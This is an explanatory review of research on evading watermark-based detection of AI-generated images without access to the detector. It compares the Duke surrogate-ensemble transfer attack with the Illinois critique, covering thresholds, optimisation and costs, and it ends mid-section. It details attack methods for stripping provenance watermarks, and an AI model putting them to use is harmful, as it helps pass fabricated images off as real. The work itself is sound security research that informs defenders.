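# A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks: can a detector be evaded by someone who has never seen it?

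## How an image watermark is detected, and what an attacker may know

*A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024), by Yuepeng Hu, Zhengyuan Jiang, Moyang Guo and Neil Zhenqiang Gong of Duke University, concludes that an attacker can strip the hidden watermark from an AI-generated image without seeing or querying the software that checks for it. The attacker trains a collection of stand-in watermarking models and computes small pixel changes that defeat them together. These changes will usually defeat the unseen detector too.

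A watermark here is a string of bits that a company hides in an image so that software can later identify the image's source. Companies that run image generators have turned to watermarks, and by October 2025 Google had put its watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. One reason is that the alternatives are poor. A label in the file's metadata is lost when someone strips the metadata, which often happens by accident, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image*, their account of Google's watermark. Detectors that look for statistical traces of generation instead of a watermark make too many mistakes. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) estimated that the best one they knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about 1 genuine image in 100. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, that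 would mean about ten million false alarms.

### Training an encoder and a decoder together

Older watermarks follow handmade rules, such as slightly changing selected frequency components, and ordinary JPEG compression can remove them. Hu and colleagues concentrate on watermarks that neural networks learn, which are much harder to remove by accident. Most of these are based on HiDDeN, which Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) built at Stanford.

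HiDDeN has an encoder, which embeds the bits, and a decoder, which reads them back. The encoder takes an image and a bit string, copies the string to every position in the image so that any region can carry any part of the message, and outputs a new image of the same size. A "noise layer" then damages that image. The decoder takes the damaged version and produces one number per bit, which is rounded to 0 or 1. Training adjusts both networks at once to reduce three quantities: the difference between the original and the marked image, the error in the recovered bits, and the success of a third network (the adversary) at telling marked images from unmarked ones. Because the noise layer damages images before they are decoded throughout training, the encoder learns to embed patterns that the decoder can still read.

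Zhu and colleagues used cropping, blurring, the replacement of some marked pixels with original ones, and JPEG compression. JPEG rounds numbers off, but the training method needs operations that change smoothly, so they substituted a smooth imitation that removes the fine detail JPEG would discard. After real JPEG compression, a model trained on the imitation recovered 85% of its bits, while a model trained with no damage recovered 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

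That experiment hid 30 bits in colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, after training on 10,000 photographs. Hu and colleagues used the same three numbers in their standard set-up, but trained on AI-generated images. Their noise layer for the models under attack applied JPEG compression at quality settings from 10 to 99, random pixel noise, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. A detector trained this way should withstand the ordinary edits made when an image is shared online. It may not withstand deliberate alterations, because the training never included the particular changes that an attacker would compute.

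Two later designs also matter for the experiments. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) added simulated camera tilt, defocus and colour shifts to the noise layer so that 100 hidden bits survive printing and re-photographing. In Stable Signature, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tune the final stage of the image generator so that every image it produces carries a fixed signature, which a HiDDeN-trained decoder reads. Google's system likewise pairs a trained encoder with a trained decoder, so the basic design is in large-scale use.

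### Counting the bits that match

A decoder returns a bit string for any image, even one that was never watermarked, so the detector compares that string with the provider's watermark. The share of bits that match is called bitwise accuracy. It should be close to 1 for a marked image that nobody has altered. For an unmarked image it should be around 0.5, because a watermark picked at random gives each decoded bit an even chance of matching, whatever the image shows (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023, *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*).

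The obvious rule is to flag an image when its bitwise accuracy exceeds some threshold τ. Jiang and colleagues showed that an attacker can beat this rule by flipping every bit, which drives the accuracy to zero. But an accuracy of zero is just as suspicious as a perfect score, since an unmarked image would almost never produce either by luck. They proposed a double-tail detector, which flags an image when the share of matching bits is either unusually high or unusually low. If T(x) is the string decoded from image x, w the provider's watermark and BA the bitwise accuracy, the detector flags x when

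BA(T(x), w) > τ or BA(T(x), w) < 1 − τ.

Flipping every bit of the watermark never evades the double-tail detector. Hu and colleagues use this detector throughout, and it is the right choice for testing an attack because any image that evades it also evades the simpler single-tail detector.

The provider sets τ by deciding how many false alarms it can tolerate. Hu and colleagues allow at most 1 unmarked image in 10,000. With n bits, the chance that an unmarked image sets off the detector is

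2 × Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over every whole number k greater than nτ and up to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n bits match. The factor of 2 is there because the low tail mirrors the high one.

With a 30-bit watermark and a false-alarm limit of 0.0001, the detector flags an image if 26 or more bits match, or if 4 or fewer do, so an altered image escapes with 5 to 25 matches. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible strings. Of these, 27,405 match the watermark in exactly 26 places, 4,060 in 27, 435 in 28, 30 in 29, and 1 in all 30. These 31,931 strings give a false-alarm rate of about 0.00003 for one tail and 0.00006 for both, which is within the limit. Also flagging images with 25 or 5 matches would add 142,506 strings to each tail and raise the rate to about 0.0003, three times the limit.

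Hu and colleagues report the threshold as 0.83, which must be 25/30 rounded down. A threshold of exactly 0.83 would flag an image with 25 matching bits, since 25/30 is about 0.833, and would exceed their limit on false alarms. The same calculation gives the cut-offs for the other two watermark lengths they test.

| Watermark length | Flagged at | Escapes at | False-alarm rate | Fewest bits that must change |
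|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 19 or more, 1 or fewer | 2 to 18 matches | 0.00004 | 2 (10%) |
| 30 bits | 26 or more, 4 or fewer | 5 to 25 matches | 0.00006 | 5 (17%) |
| 64 bits | 48 or more, 16 or fewer | 17 to 47 matches | 0.00008 | 17 (27%) |

The last column assumes the decoder read every bit of the watermark correctly before the attack. If it already got a bit or two wrong, the attacker needs to flip fewer bits.

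Evading detection is therefore much easier than erasing the watermark. An image can keep 25 of its 30 bits and still pass as unmarked. The 85% of bits that HiDDeN recovered after JPEG compression would be 25.5 of 30, right at the edge of this detector's threshold, which is one reason the stronger training in the Duke experiments matters. With more bits, the matches on unmarked images cluster more tightly around one half, so the provider can set τ lower. At 256 bits, Jiang and colleagues put the double-tail threshold at about 0.621, so an attacker would have to flip roughly 38% of the string. This makes evasion rates (the share of altered watermarked images that the detector no longer flags) hard to compare across watermarks of different lengths.

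An attacker can also fail by flipping too many bits, because flipping 26 or more of the 30 puts the image in the lower tail, where the detector still catches it. Someone who cannot see the decoder therefore has to flip enough bits to evade detection without flipping nearly all of them.

The false-alarm sum assumes that each bit matches with probability one half. This is true on average over all the watermarks a provider might pick, but not always for the single watermark it keeps. If the decoder tends to return particular bits for unmarked images, an unlucky choice of watermark will produce more false alarms than the sum predicts. Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder's output on unmarked images was correlated and highly biased, and they had to add a correcting step. Gowal and colleagues measure false alarms on large sets of images instead of using simulated rates. The thresholds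 in the Duke experiments are best read as nominal. It is not clear that this favours the attack, since a provider that found too many false alarms would have to raise τ, and more altered images would then go undetected.

### What the attacker can see

How hard evasion is depends mostly on access, and researchers distinguish three settings.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has a copy of the decoder, which is enough to calculate how each pixel affects each bit. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker still lacks the encoder and the watermark itself. Not knowing the watermark hinders the attacker little, because they can alter the image until it decodes to something close to a random string, which matches any watermark in about half its bits, as an unmarked image would. An attacker could realistically get the decoder if the provider publishes it, as happened with Stable Diffusion's,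 builds it into an app that someone takes apart, or shares it with a partner who leaks it.

A black-box attacker can only submit images, see whether the detector flags them, and try again with changes. One approach starts with a version of the image so degraded that the detector no longer flags it, then moves step by step back towards the original, checking each time that it still isn't flagged. Jiang and colleagues found that dozens of queries were enough. The attacker doesn't need access to an official detection service. If a social network blocks images that carry the watermark, the attacker can upload one and see whether it is blocked.

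The no-box attacker has neither the decoder nor the detector's results. This is the setting of the Duke paper, and it applies when a provider keeps its detector private and opens it only to trusted customers, as Google did with trusted testers in October 2025.

There were decent reasons to think a provider in this position was safe. Earlier no-box attacks had mostly failed against learned watermarks. In 2018, Zhu and colleagues also found that separately trained copies of HiDDeN hide their bits in different ways. With access to one trained HiDDeN model, a standard tool for spotting hidden messages identified that model's marked images with 98% accuracy. When the tool instead had access to five other models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting points, its accuracy on a sixth fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Spotting a mark is a different task from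 disrupting it, so this result does not settle whether an attack would carry over. Still, it suggests that what an attacker learns from one model may be of little use against another, even when the two differ only in their random starting points.

In their threat model, Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the encoder, the decoder, the architecture of either, the watermark, its length, the detection threshold or the provider's training data. Without the length and the threshold, the attacker cannot know whether evading detection takes 2 flipped bits or 17, and cannot tell whether an attempt has worked.

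The attacker has a watermarked image from the provider's service, a separate collection of images, and enough computing power to train many surrogate models, which stand in for the provider's model (the target model). The attacker tries to find the smallest perturbation, or change to the pixels, that stops the target detector from flagging the image while leaving it looking the same. An attacker might do this to spread a fabricated picture as real or to claim a generated one as their own work.

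That list of what is hidden from the attacker does not include the watermarking method. An attacker who doesn't know the provider's architecture might still guess correctly that the watermark is something like HiDDeN or StegaStamp. Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking*, define the no-box setting more strictly, as one in which the attacker knows nothing about the detector or the text prompts behind the images. They argue that an attacker whose surrogates share the target's method and training set-up has used knowledge that this definition rules out.

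## The case that unseen detectors can be evaded

Until 2024, most of the evidence that private detectors were safe came from failed attacks. Jiang and colleagues had trained a single surrogate watermarking model and altered images until the surrogate decoded a random string from them. An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Image Watermarks*, used no watermarking model and treated the detector as an ordinary image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Both approaches had little success against learned watermarks. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers were wrong to conclude from this that private detectors were safe, because the attacks were weak.

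A change computed against one surrogate can depend on features that only that surrogate has. Zhu and colleagues found that separately trained copies of HiDDeN hide their bits in different ways, so each copy may have many such features.

A classifier also gives only one verdict on the whole image, while a watermark decoder returns dozens of separate bits for the detector to count. That verdict can be right for reasons unrelated to the watermark. In one attack that Hu and colleagues tested for comparison, the classifier learned from 8,000 watermarked images from one generator and 8,000 unmarked images from another, DALL-E 2. It could score well by telling the two generators apart, without learning anything about the watermark.

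### One perturbation for many decoders

The attacker first trains each surrogate on a separate random sample of the collected images. The surrogates can also differ in architecture and watermark length. The attack then uses only their decoders, since detection involves only the provider's decoder.

A pixel pattern that disrupts one decoder may work because of a quirk in that decoder. A pattern that disrupts dozens at once more likely affects something they have in common, which the provider's decoder may have too. This is the attack's central assumption, and Hu and colleagues support it with a theorem and experiments.

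To compute such a pattern, the attacker has to choose what each surrogate should decode from the altered image. This is the surrogate's target bitstring. (No surrogate put a watermark in the image, so the string it decodes beforehand is arbitrary.) Hu and colleagues compare three choices:

- **Random-different:** each surrogate gets its own random string. If all the surrogates decode random strings, the provider's decoder probably will too, and about half its bits will match the watermark.
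- **Random-same:** all the surrogates get one random string. The hope is that a single shared string is easier to reach and that the provider's decoder will return it as well.
- **Inverse-decode:** each surrogate gets the opposite of whatever it decoded before the attack, with every 0 turned into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

Targeting the inverse of the original string needs smaller changes to the image than targeting a random string, even though the inverse differs in every bit. A random string differs from the original in about half its bits, chosen by chance, and some of those will flip only after large changes to the pixels. When the target is the inverse, flipping any bit counts as progress, so the search tends to flip the easy bits first and can stop before it has to flip the hard ones.

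The search also has to stop early, because a complete inversion that carried over to the provider's decoder would set off the double-tail detector. Hu and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the stopping point. At the strictest setting, the search continued until the surrogates' bits agreed with the inverse strings 90% of the time on average, and the evasion rate rose as they added surrogates and then fell. A 30-bit target that followed the surrogates exactly would have only 3 bits matching the watermark, and the detector flags anything below 5.

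The attack usually flips a smaller share of the target's bits than of the surrogates' bits. Wu and Chandrasekaran reran it with 50 surrogates against a 30-bit HiDDeN model and measured an average bitwise accuracy of 0.47, or about 14 matching bits out of 30, which is roughly what an unmarked image would give. The attack flips well over half the surrogates' bits, so its weaker effect on the target leaves the image near the middle of the range that escapes detection.

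### The optimisation problem

Hu and colleagues look for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise (1/m) Σ l(Sᵢ(x + δ), tᵢ)

subject to ‖δ‖∞ < r and (1/m) Σ BA(Sᵢ(x + δ), tᵢ) > 1 − ε,

where both sums run over the surrogates, i = 1 to m. The symbols are:

- x is the watermarked image, and x + δ is the altered one.
- m is the number of surrogates.
- Sᵢ(x + δ) is what surrogate i decodes from the altered image, and tᵢ is its target bitstring.
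- l is the distance between the two, measured as the mean squared difference between their bits.
- ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and r is the limit on it.
- BA is bitwise accuracy, here the share of a surrogate's decoded bits that match its target bitstring.
- ε sets how far short of a perfect match the search may stop.

The first line minimizes the average distance between the surrogates' outputs and their target bitstrings. The constraints limit the damage to the image and set how much those outputs must change.

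This is a relaxed version of the original problem, which was to find the smallest perturbation that makes every surrogate decode its target bitstring exactly. That problem is too hard to solve directly. The relaxed version limits the perturbation's size but doesn't minimize it. The search keeps the perturbation small by starting from the unaltered image, moving in steps and stopping once the surrogates' outputs have changed enough, so smaller perturbations may also work.

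A simpler method would be to compute a separate perturbation for each surrogate and take the average. Hu and colleagues tried this and found that it fails. Their explanation is that averaging destroys the patterns that made each perturbation work. This is plausible, because in an average of 100 perturbations each contributes a hundredth of its original strength, and where two of them push a pixel in opposite directions they cancel out. The joint search combines information from all the surrogates at every step, so if a step helps with some decoders and hurts with others, later steps can correct for it.

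"A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks" compares nine variants of the attack against a 30-bit detector, combining each of three ways to choose the target bitstring with joint optimisation, the mean of separate perturbations, or their median. Only the three jointly optimised variants evaded detection. Of these, the one using the inverse target reached 100% evasion with fewer surrogates and less distortion. The two using random targets performed about equally well, so giving every surrogate the same string had no clear benefit, as one would expect if separately trained models do not share a code.

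### Evasion rates against HiDDeN

In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues trained the surrogates on images from DALL-E 2 and the target models on images from two other generators, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. They then attacked 1,000 watermarked test images from each of those two.

Every surrogate in these experiments was a 30-bit HiDDeN model with the same fairly simple convolutional network (CNN), which scans an image for local patterns. The method allows more variety, but using similar surrogates made it easier to see the effects of changing their number and of attacking a target that differed from them. Some targets had the same CNN architecture, while others used a larger encoder and a decoder based on ResNet-18, a deeper standard network. The targets' watermarks were 20, 30 or 64 bits long. Two architectures, three lengths and two image sources made 12 combinations.

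With 100 surrogates, the attack evaded detection more than 85% of the time in all 12. Hu and colleagues give these figures for images from Stable Diffusion:

| Target | Surrogates | Evasion rate | Average largest pixel change (share of full range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 30 bits | 40 | 100% | 0.09 |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 40 | 85% | 0.08 |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 60 | 100% | 0.14 |
| ResNet, 64 bits | 100 | about 85% | 0.15 |

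The attack therefore still works when the target's architecture differs from the surrogates', but it needs more surrogates and more distortion. The effect of watermark length is less clear. The 64-bit target is harder to evade, which could be because its length differs from the surrogates' or because its detector requires the attacker to flip at least 27% of the bits, compared with 17% at 30 bits. Hu and colleagues report that the attack is also harder when the target's watermark is shorter than the surrogates' than when the lengths match. This is better evidence that the mismatch itself matters, because a 20-bit detector should be the easiest of the three to evade.

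Wu and Chandrasekaran reproduced the central result, though they dispute what it means. They ran the attack on 1,000 images, using the surrogates and the HiDDeN target that the Duke team had shared. With 50 surrogates, 99.8% of the images escaped detection, compared with 0.5% before the attack. With fewer than 5 surrogates, the evasion rate was close to zero, which fits the explanation for why the earlier single-surrogate attack failed.

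### Comparison with other attacks

Hu and colleagues ran the earlier attacks against the ResNet targets, and most of them evaded detection about 0% of the time. They gave some of these attacks considerable help, such as providing the single-surrogate attack of Jiang and colleagues with a surrogate that had the target's own architecture. The best earlier attack, which used a classifier trained to tell two different watermarks apart, evaded detection about 10% of the time on Stable Diffusion images with 20-bit and 30-bit watermarks, but it needed access to the provider's encoder.

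They also trained 100 classifiers and applied a recent method for fooling many classifiers at once, but the evasion rate was still low. The number of surrogates alone therefore does not explain why the attack succeeds, and it seems to matter that the surrogates decode watermarks. But the classifiers learned from watermarked images made by one generator and unmarked images made by another, so they may have learned little about the watermark. Classifiers with better training data might have done better.

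The transfer attack's advantage over DiffPure is that it preserves the image better. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. Hu and colleagues limited how much DiffPure could alter the images, to keep image quality similar to that of their own attack, and its evasion rate was low. Wu and Chandrasekaran ran DiffPure without that limit against the 30-bit HiDDeN target, and it evaded detection 69% of the time at its lightest setting and 97% at the next. But it damaged the images much more, scoring 0.08 and 0.12 at those settings on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where lower is better, compared with 0.02 for the transfer attack with 50 surrogates.

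Hu and colleagues also tried to match the attack's evasion rate with ordinary edits, increasing the strength of JPEG compression, random noise, blur, and brightness and contrast changes. All of these edits had to alter the pixels much more than the attack did. Against some targets, brightness and contrast changes never got past 50% or 75% evasion at any strength.

### How much the images change

The pixel figures in the results table give the largest change to any pixel in each image, averaged over the test images. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, 0.09 of the range is about 23 levels and 0.14 is about 36. Changes of that size could be visible, depending on where they fall and how many pixels they affect, neither of which these figures measure.

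Hu and colleagues also report structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the texture, brightness and contrast of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The average SSIM between the altered and watermarked images stayed above 0.92 when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 of its range, and above 0.97 when the limit was 0.1. The tighter limit also lowered the evasion rate. These scores support the claim that the images remain usable, but they don't show that nobody would notice the difference.

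Using more surrogates generally distorts the image more. Going from 40 to 60 surrogates against the 30-bit ResNet target raised evasion from 85% to 100%, but it also raised the average largest pixel change from 0.08 to 0.14. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger change, but not all of it can, because ordinary edits need much larger changes to reach the same evasion rates.

### What the attack costs

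Hu and colleagues measured costs on a single graphics processor (GPU):

| Attack | Training time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the features a standard network extracts | Pretraining of that network | 72 s |
| One classifier, marked against unmarked images | Pretraining plus 0.11 h | 77 s |
| One classifier, two different watermarks | Pretraining plus 0.11 h | 78 s |
| 100 classifiers together | Pretraining plus 0.11 h | 27 s |
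| DiffPure | Training of a diffusion model | 9 s |
| One surrogate watermarking model | 17.06 h | 187 s |
| Many surrogate watermarking models | 6.50 h | 178 s |

The 6.50 hours in the last row are probably the training time for one surrogate rather than all 100, though this is unclear. The table lists the same 0.11 hours for 100 classifiers as for one, so it appears to give training time per model. The single surrogate in the row above, which had the larger ResNet architecture, took 17 hours. If 6.50 hours covered 100 surrogates, each would have taken less than four minutes, which is hard to believe even for a simpler network.

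On that reading, training 40 surrogates would take 260 hours, or about 11 days on one GPU, and training 100 would take 650 hours, or about 27 days. That is a lot for a casual user but not for an organised group. An attacker can train the surrogates in parallel on separate machines, and has to train them only once because the same set works for every image.

The time per image is less of an obstacle than it appears from the table. With 50 surrogates on a newer GPU, Wu and Chandrasekaran recorded a total attack time of 2,493 seconds. If that covers all 1,000 of their test images, as their discussion implies, the attack takes about 2.5 seconds per image. Neither team's time per image includes training.

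### Beyond HiDDeN

Hu and colleagues first used only HiDDeN models as surrogates and targets. They then trained equal numbers of HiDDeN and StegaStamp surrogates and attacked five targets: HiDDeN, StegaStamp, Stable Signature, and "smoothed" versions of the first two, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. With 100 surrogates, the attack evaded each of the five detectors more than 77% of the time. This is their broadest evidence that the attack carries over between watermarking methods, though it is disputed how much the five targets differ from the surrogates.

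Hu and colleagues also used HiDDeN surrogates to attack DWT-DCT, an older handmade watermark that Stable Diffusion uses. The attack again reached high evasion rates, but it needed more surrogates than it did against learned watermarks. DWT-DCT plainly uses a different method from the surrogates, but handmade watermarks are fragile, so this result is only weak evidence that the attack would work against sturdier watermarks of an unfamiliar kind. The researchers acknowledge that a provider could design a watermark entirely unlike the attacker's surrogates, and that they do not know whether their attack would work against it.

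## The case that the attack works only on detectors like its surrogates

In most of the Duke experiments, the surrogates and the target were all HiDDeN models that took images of the same size and were trained on similar kinds of damage. Wu and Chandrasekaran, at the University of Illinois, argue that the attack succeeds because of this similarity. They call it alignment, meaning how far the surrogate and target share a watermarking method, architecture, watermark length, image size and training set-up. They say the Duke team matched most of these and varied little beyond the training images and the watermark itself. That slightly understates the differences, since some Duke targets had 20-bit or 64-bit watermarks and a deeper decoder. But every target in the main experiments was still a HiDDeN model, and an attacker who knew nothing about the target could have chosen the same method only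 by luck.

### HiDDeN surrogates against other watermarks

To test how much the attack depends on the surrogates resembling the target detector, Wu and Chandrasekaran used up to 50 of the Duke team's HiDDeN surrogates at a time to attack the watermarking methods HiDDeN, StegaStamp, RivaGAN and MBRS. RivaGAN comes from work on video and learns which parts of a picture should carry which bits. MBRS follows HiDDeN's overall design but is trained more heavily against JPEG compression and processes the bits more elaborately before hiding them.

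Only HiDDeN fell. Against the other methods, the evasion rate was never higher than 21.1%.

The targets differed from the surrogates in several ways at once. The surrogates used 30-bit watermarks, took images 128 pixels wide and were trained on pictures from DALL-E 2. The last column below applies the Duke team's false-alarm limit to each watermark length.

| Target | Bits | Image width | Training images | Fewest bits that must change |
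|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 30 | 128 | Stable Diffusion | 5 (17%) |
| RivaGAN | 32 | 256 | Film clips | 5 (16%) |
| MBRS, partly matched | 64 | 128 | DALL-E 2 | 17 (27%) |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 400 | Flickr photographs | 31 (31%) |
| MBRS, as released | 256 | 256 | ImageNet photographs | 97 (38%) |

StegaStamp and MBRS may have resisted the attack partly because an attacker has to flip a larger share of their bits. That can't explain why RivaGAN resisted it, since RivaGAN and HiDDeN both require five flipped bits. RivaGAN's method, image size or training must have protected it.

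MBRS gives the cleanest comparison. Wu and Chandrasekaran retrained it on the surrogates' DALL-E 2 images, with the same image size and kinds of damage. They could not match the surrogates' 30-bit watermark length, because MBRS arranges its bits in a square and doubles the sides several times, so the number of bits has to be a power of 4. They used 64, the nearest practical value. The attack still failed, as it did against the released 256-bit version, so matching the training images, image size and kinds of damage was not enough for it to work.

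Wu and Chandrasekaran did not train MBRS or RivaGAN surrogates and use them to attack those methods, so it is hard to say whether the two watermarks survived because the surrogates were unlike them or because they are harder to attack in general. The Duke paper comes close to this test for StegaStamp. StegaStamp resisted surrogates that were all HiDDeN models, but Hu and colleagues evaded its detector when half of their surrogates were StegaStamp models. This is probably the best evidence that resemblance matters, although the two teams also used different numbers of surrogates and different limits on the pixel changes.

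The number of surrogates could matter a lot. Hu and colleagues needed 100 to evade their 64-bit ResNet target about 85% of the time. Wu and Chandrasekaran stopped at 50 because the attack's running time was rising quickly. Their result shows that the attack does not transfer to these methods with 50 HiDDeN surrogates, but it might have done better with 100.

### Two different limits of 0.25

Both papers limit the change to any pixel value to 0.25, but they appear to measure it on different scales. The models represent pixel values as numbers from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Hu and colleagues halve the measured change to express it as a share of that range. Wu and Chandrasekaran report the largest change without halving it, so their 0.25 is 0.125 of the full range, or about 32 of 255 brightness levels.

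The Duke limit must be looser than that. Hu and colleagues report that the largest change to an image averaged 0.14 and 0.15 against two of their ResNet targets, which a cap of 0.125 would rule out. Their 0.25 therefore seems to mean a quarter of the full range, or about 64 levels. The difference may be unintentional, since Wu and Chandrasekaran say they left the attack's settings unchanged.

The tighter limit did little to weaken the attack on the matching HiDDeN target. Wu and Chandrasekaran measured an average largest change of 0.195 with 50 surrogates. Halved for comparison, that is about 0.098, close to the 0.09 that Hu and colleagues report with 40. The limit matters more for harder targets, because Hu and colleagues needed changes above it to beat some of them. Wu and Chandrasekaran's attack failed against StegaStamp, RivaGAN and MBRS with about half the pixel budget that Hu and colleagues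 allowed. A rerun with the full budget and 100 surrogates would be a fairer test.

### One surrogate can be enough when the set-ups match

Wu and Chandrasekaran also tested whether an attacker needs dozens of surrogates when the target matches them. They devised an attack that takes little computation, with one surrogate and no optimisation, and compared it with the Duke attack using 50 surrogates. The simpler attack did as well or better in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture, watermark length and image source that Hu and colleagues had used. The exception was a 20-bit ResNet target trained on Stable Diffusion images, where the Duke attack did slightly better.

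Against the standard 30-bit target, the faster attack evaded detection for all 1,000 images, compared with 99.8% for the Duke attack, and took 0.4 seconds instead of 2,493. But the Duke optimisation made the changes to the images much less noticeable, with an average LPIPS score (a measure of visible difference) of 0.018, compared with 0.077 for the faster attack.

The count of 11 out of 12 probably overstates the single-surrogate attack's advantage over the Duke attack. The tighter pixel limit may have weakened the Duke attack on the ResNet targets. For the 64-bit CNN targets, Wu and Chandrasekaran had to change the training settings because the original ones produced models that didn't read their own bits accurately enough. The Duke attack then did much worse than the single-surrogate attack, and they suspect the new settings were the cause. The single-surrogate attack's results also varied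 noticeably across the ten surrogates they tried, so an attacker with only one might do worse.

Even so, the comparison weakens Hu and colleagues' explanation for why the attack works, which is that a perturbation has to defeat many surrogates before it affects something they share with the target. If a single surrogate is enough, separately trained HiDDeN models must already have a lot in common. The earlier single-surrogate attack may have failed because its optimisation found a small change that was too specific to one decoder, though neither paper tests this.

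A provider that uses a well-known method still has reason to worry, because an attacker who guesses the method correctly may need far less computing power than the Duke paper suggests. If the guess is wrong, this less demanding attack also fails. Wu and Chandrasekaran tried it with HiDDeN surrogates on HiDDeN and the other methods, and it worked only on HiDDeN.

### How far the Duke evidence reaches

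Hu and colleagues respond to the charge of narrowness mainly with an experiment that used mixed surrogates, half HiDDeN and half StegaStamp. Four of its five targets were HiDDeN, StegaStamp and the smoothed versions of each. The smoothed versions use the same watermarking methods, but the detector adds random noise to several copies of the image, decodes each one and uses the median bitwise accuracy. The fifth target, Stable Signature, has a decoder that comes from HiDDeN training. As Wu and Chandrasekaran point out, the experiment does not test a method that is foreign to the surrogates.

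Mixed surrogates partly address this criticism, because an attacker doesn't have to know which method the provider chose if the surrogates cover every likely candidate. Training models of each published method requires computing power but no inside knowledge, and Hu and colleagues showed that combining two methods in one attack can work against both. They did not test how well this scales. With ten methods, a perturbation would have to work against many more decoders that have little in common, so it might need to be larger or might be less effective against each.

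The other evidence that the attack works more widely is its success against the hand-designed DWT-DCT watermark using HiDDeN surrogates. Hu and colleagues say that the attack needed more surrogates here because the target was so different, and that extra surrogates add diversity. A simpler explanation is that extra surrogates generally make the perturbation larger, and almost any change of that size might defeat such a fragile watermark. Comparing the attack with random noise of equal strength would help distinguish the two explanations.

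The Duke team narrowed its claim over time. In an earlier version of the paper, where every surrogate was a HiDDeN model, the team concluded that watermark-based detection is "not robust to transfer attacks in the no-box setting". The final abstract limits this conclusion to detectors "based on existing watermarking methods", and in the final paper the team says it is "unclear" whether the attack would succeed against an entirely new method. The two teams roughly agree on that last point. They disagree mainly about whether a setting should be called no-box when the surrogates include the target's method.

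### What later studies add

No other team appears to have run the Duke attack against watermarking methods that its surrogates don't cover. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different no-box attack on seven watermarks, including HiDDeN and StegaStamp, but compared it only with ordinary distortions and two other attacks. *When There Is No Decoder* (2025) attributes the Duke attack's success to overlap between the many surrogate decoders and the target decoder. This explanation is close to the Illinois interpretation, but it is a comment on the earlier work, not the result of a new test.

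Two newer papers bear on the question indirectly. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second watermark to an image suppresses the first, for all eight methods tried. For watermarks added to an existing image, such as HiDDeN's, it recommends using the same method for the second watermark, which suggests that resemblance between attack and target helps there too. For watermarks built in during generation, it recommends one fixed method whatever the target, so resemblance may not always be necessary. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) turned 26 watermarking methods into attacks of this kind and tested them against 32 methods. Some watermarks that withstood ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable to these attacks.

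*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* also weakens the claim that an attacker cannot know the target's watermarking method. A small classifier identified the method from the image alone with high accuracy. It presumably recognises only methods it was trained on, so a provider with a private design would keep some protection.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyEraseAgent*, suggest that an attacker may not need to train surrogates. Their attack uses publicly available decoders, never consults the target's, and succeeded 94.8% of the time across 11 watermarking systems. Their test is lenient, though, which weakens the evidence that decoders for one method can help against another. They count an attack as successful once 10% of the bits decode wrongly, but a 30-bit detector with the Duke threshold would still flag an image with three wrong bits. The attack also combines several kinds of image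 edit, and a standard noise-removal filter alone met the same test 61.6% of the time, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from transfer between decoders. The study discusses the Duke attack but does not include it in the comparison.

### What the transfer theorem proves

Hu and colleagues also give a theorem about how well the attack transfers, but it doesn't show that an attack that works on the surrogates must also work on an unseen target. If it did, it would count heavily against the Illinois position.

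The theorem concerns one bit of the watermark, bit j. Let β be the probability that the target decoder reads this bit correctly before the attack. Let p be the probability that the attack flips what the target reads there, given what the surrogates decode from the altered image. Then

max(β − p, 0) ≤ Pr(bit j still matches the watermark) ≤ 1 − |p + β − 1|.

A bit matches after the attack if the decoder read it correctly before and the attack did not flip it, or if the decoder read it wrongly before and the attack flipped it. The bounds cover every way those events could overlap.

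Suppose the decoder normally reads a bit correctly 99% of the time, so β = 0.99. If the attack flips the bit half the time, p = 0.5 and the probability of a match lies between 0.49 and 0.51. A 30-bit watermark would then match in about 15 places, and the image would escape. If p = 0.1, the probability lies between 0.89 and 0.91. About 27 bits would match, and the detector would flag the typical image. (Some would still get through. If each bit independently had a 0.9 chance of matching, about 18% of images would have 25 matches or fewer.)

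The argument therefore depends on p. The same inequality would hold for JPEG compression or any other alteration, with p as the probability that the alteration flips a bit. The inequality does not show that p is large for an unseen target, which is the point in dispute.

To calculate p, Hu and colleagues measure how often the target's bits agree with each surrogate's before and after the attack. These measurements require the target decoder, so a no-box attacker cannot make them, as Wu and Chandrasekaran note. They add that a similar derivation would cover their own low-resource attack, so the theorem doesn't explain what is special about optimising against many surrogates.

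Hu and colleagues compared the bounds with experiments, and the target's measured accuracy fell inside them in all but a few cases. They attribute the exceptions to using only 1,000 images for their estimates. But they estimated the bounds from the target's behaviour on those same test images, so the agreement is a reasonable check on the calculation but not a prediction about a decoder nobody has examined.

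The theorem also assumes that each bit of the target depends only on the bits in the same position in the surrogates. There is no obvious reason for the seventh bit of one model to correspond to the seventh bit of another trained separately. When the target has more bits than the surrogates, the bounds for the extra bits run from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. With 30-bit surrogates and a 64-bit target, this applies to 34 bits.

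### A conflict between the assumptions

There is a further problem in the derivation of p. What follows is a check using elementary probability, not a published finding.

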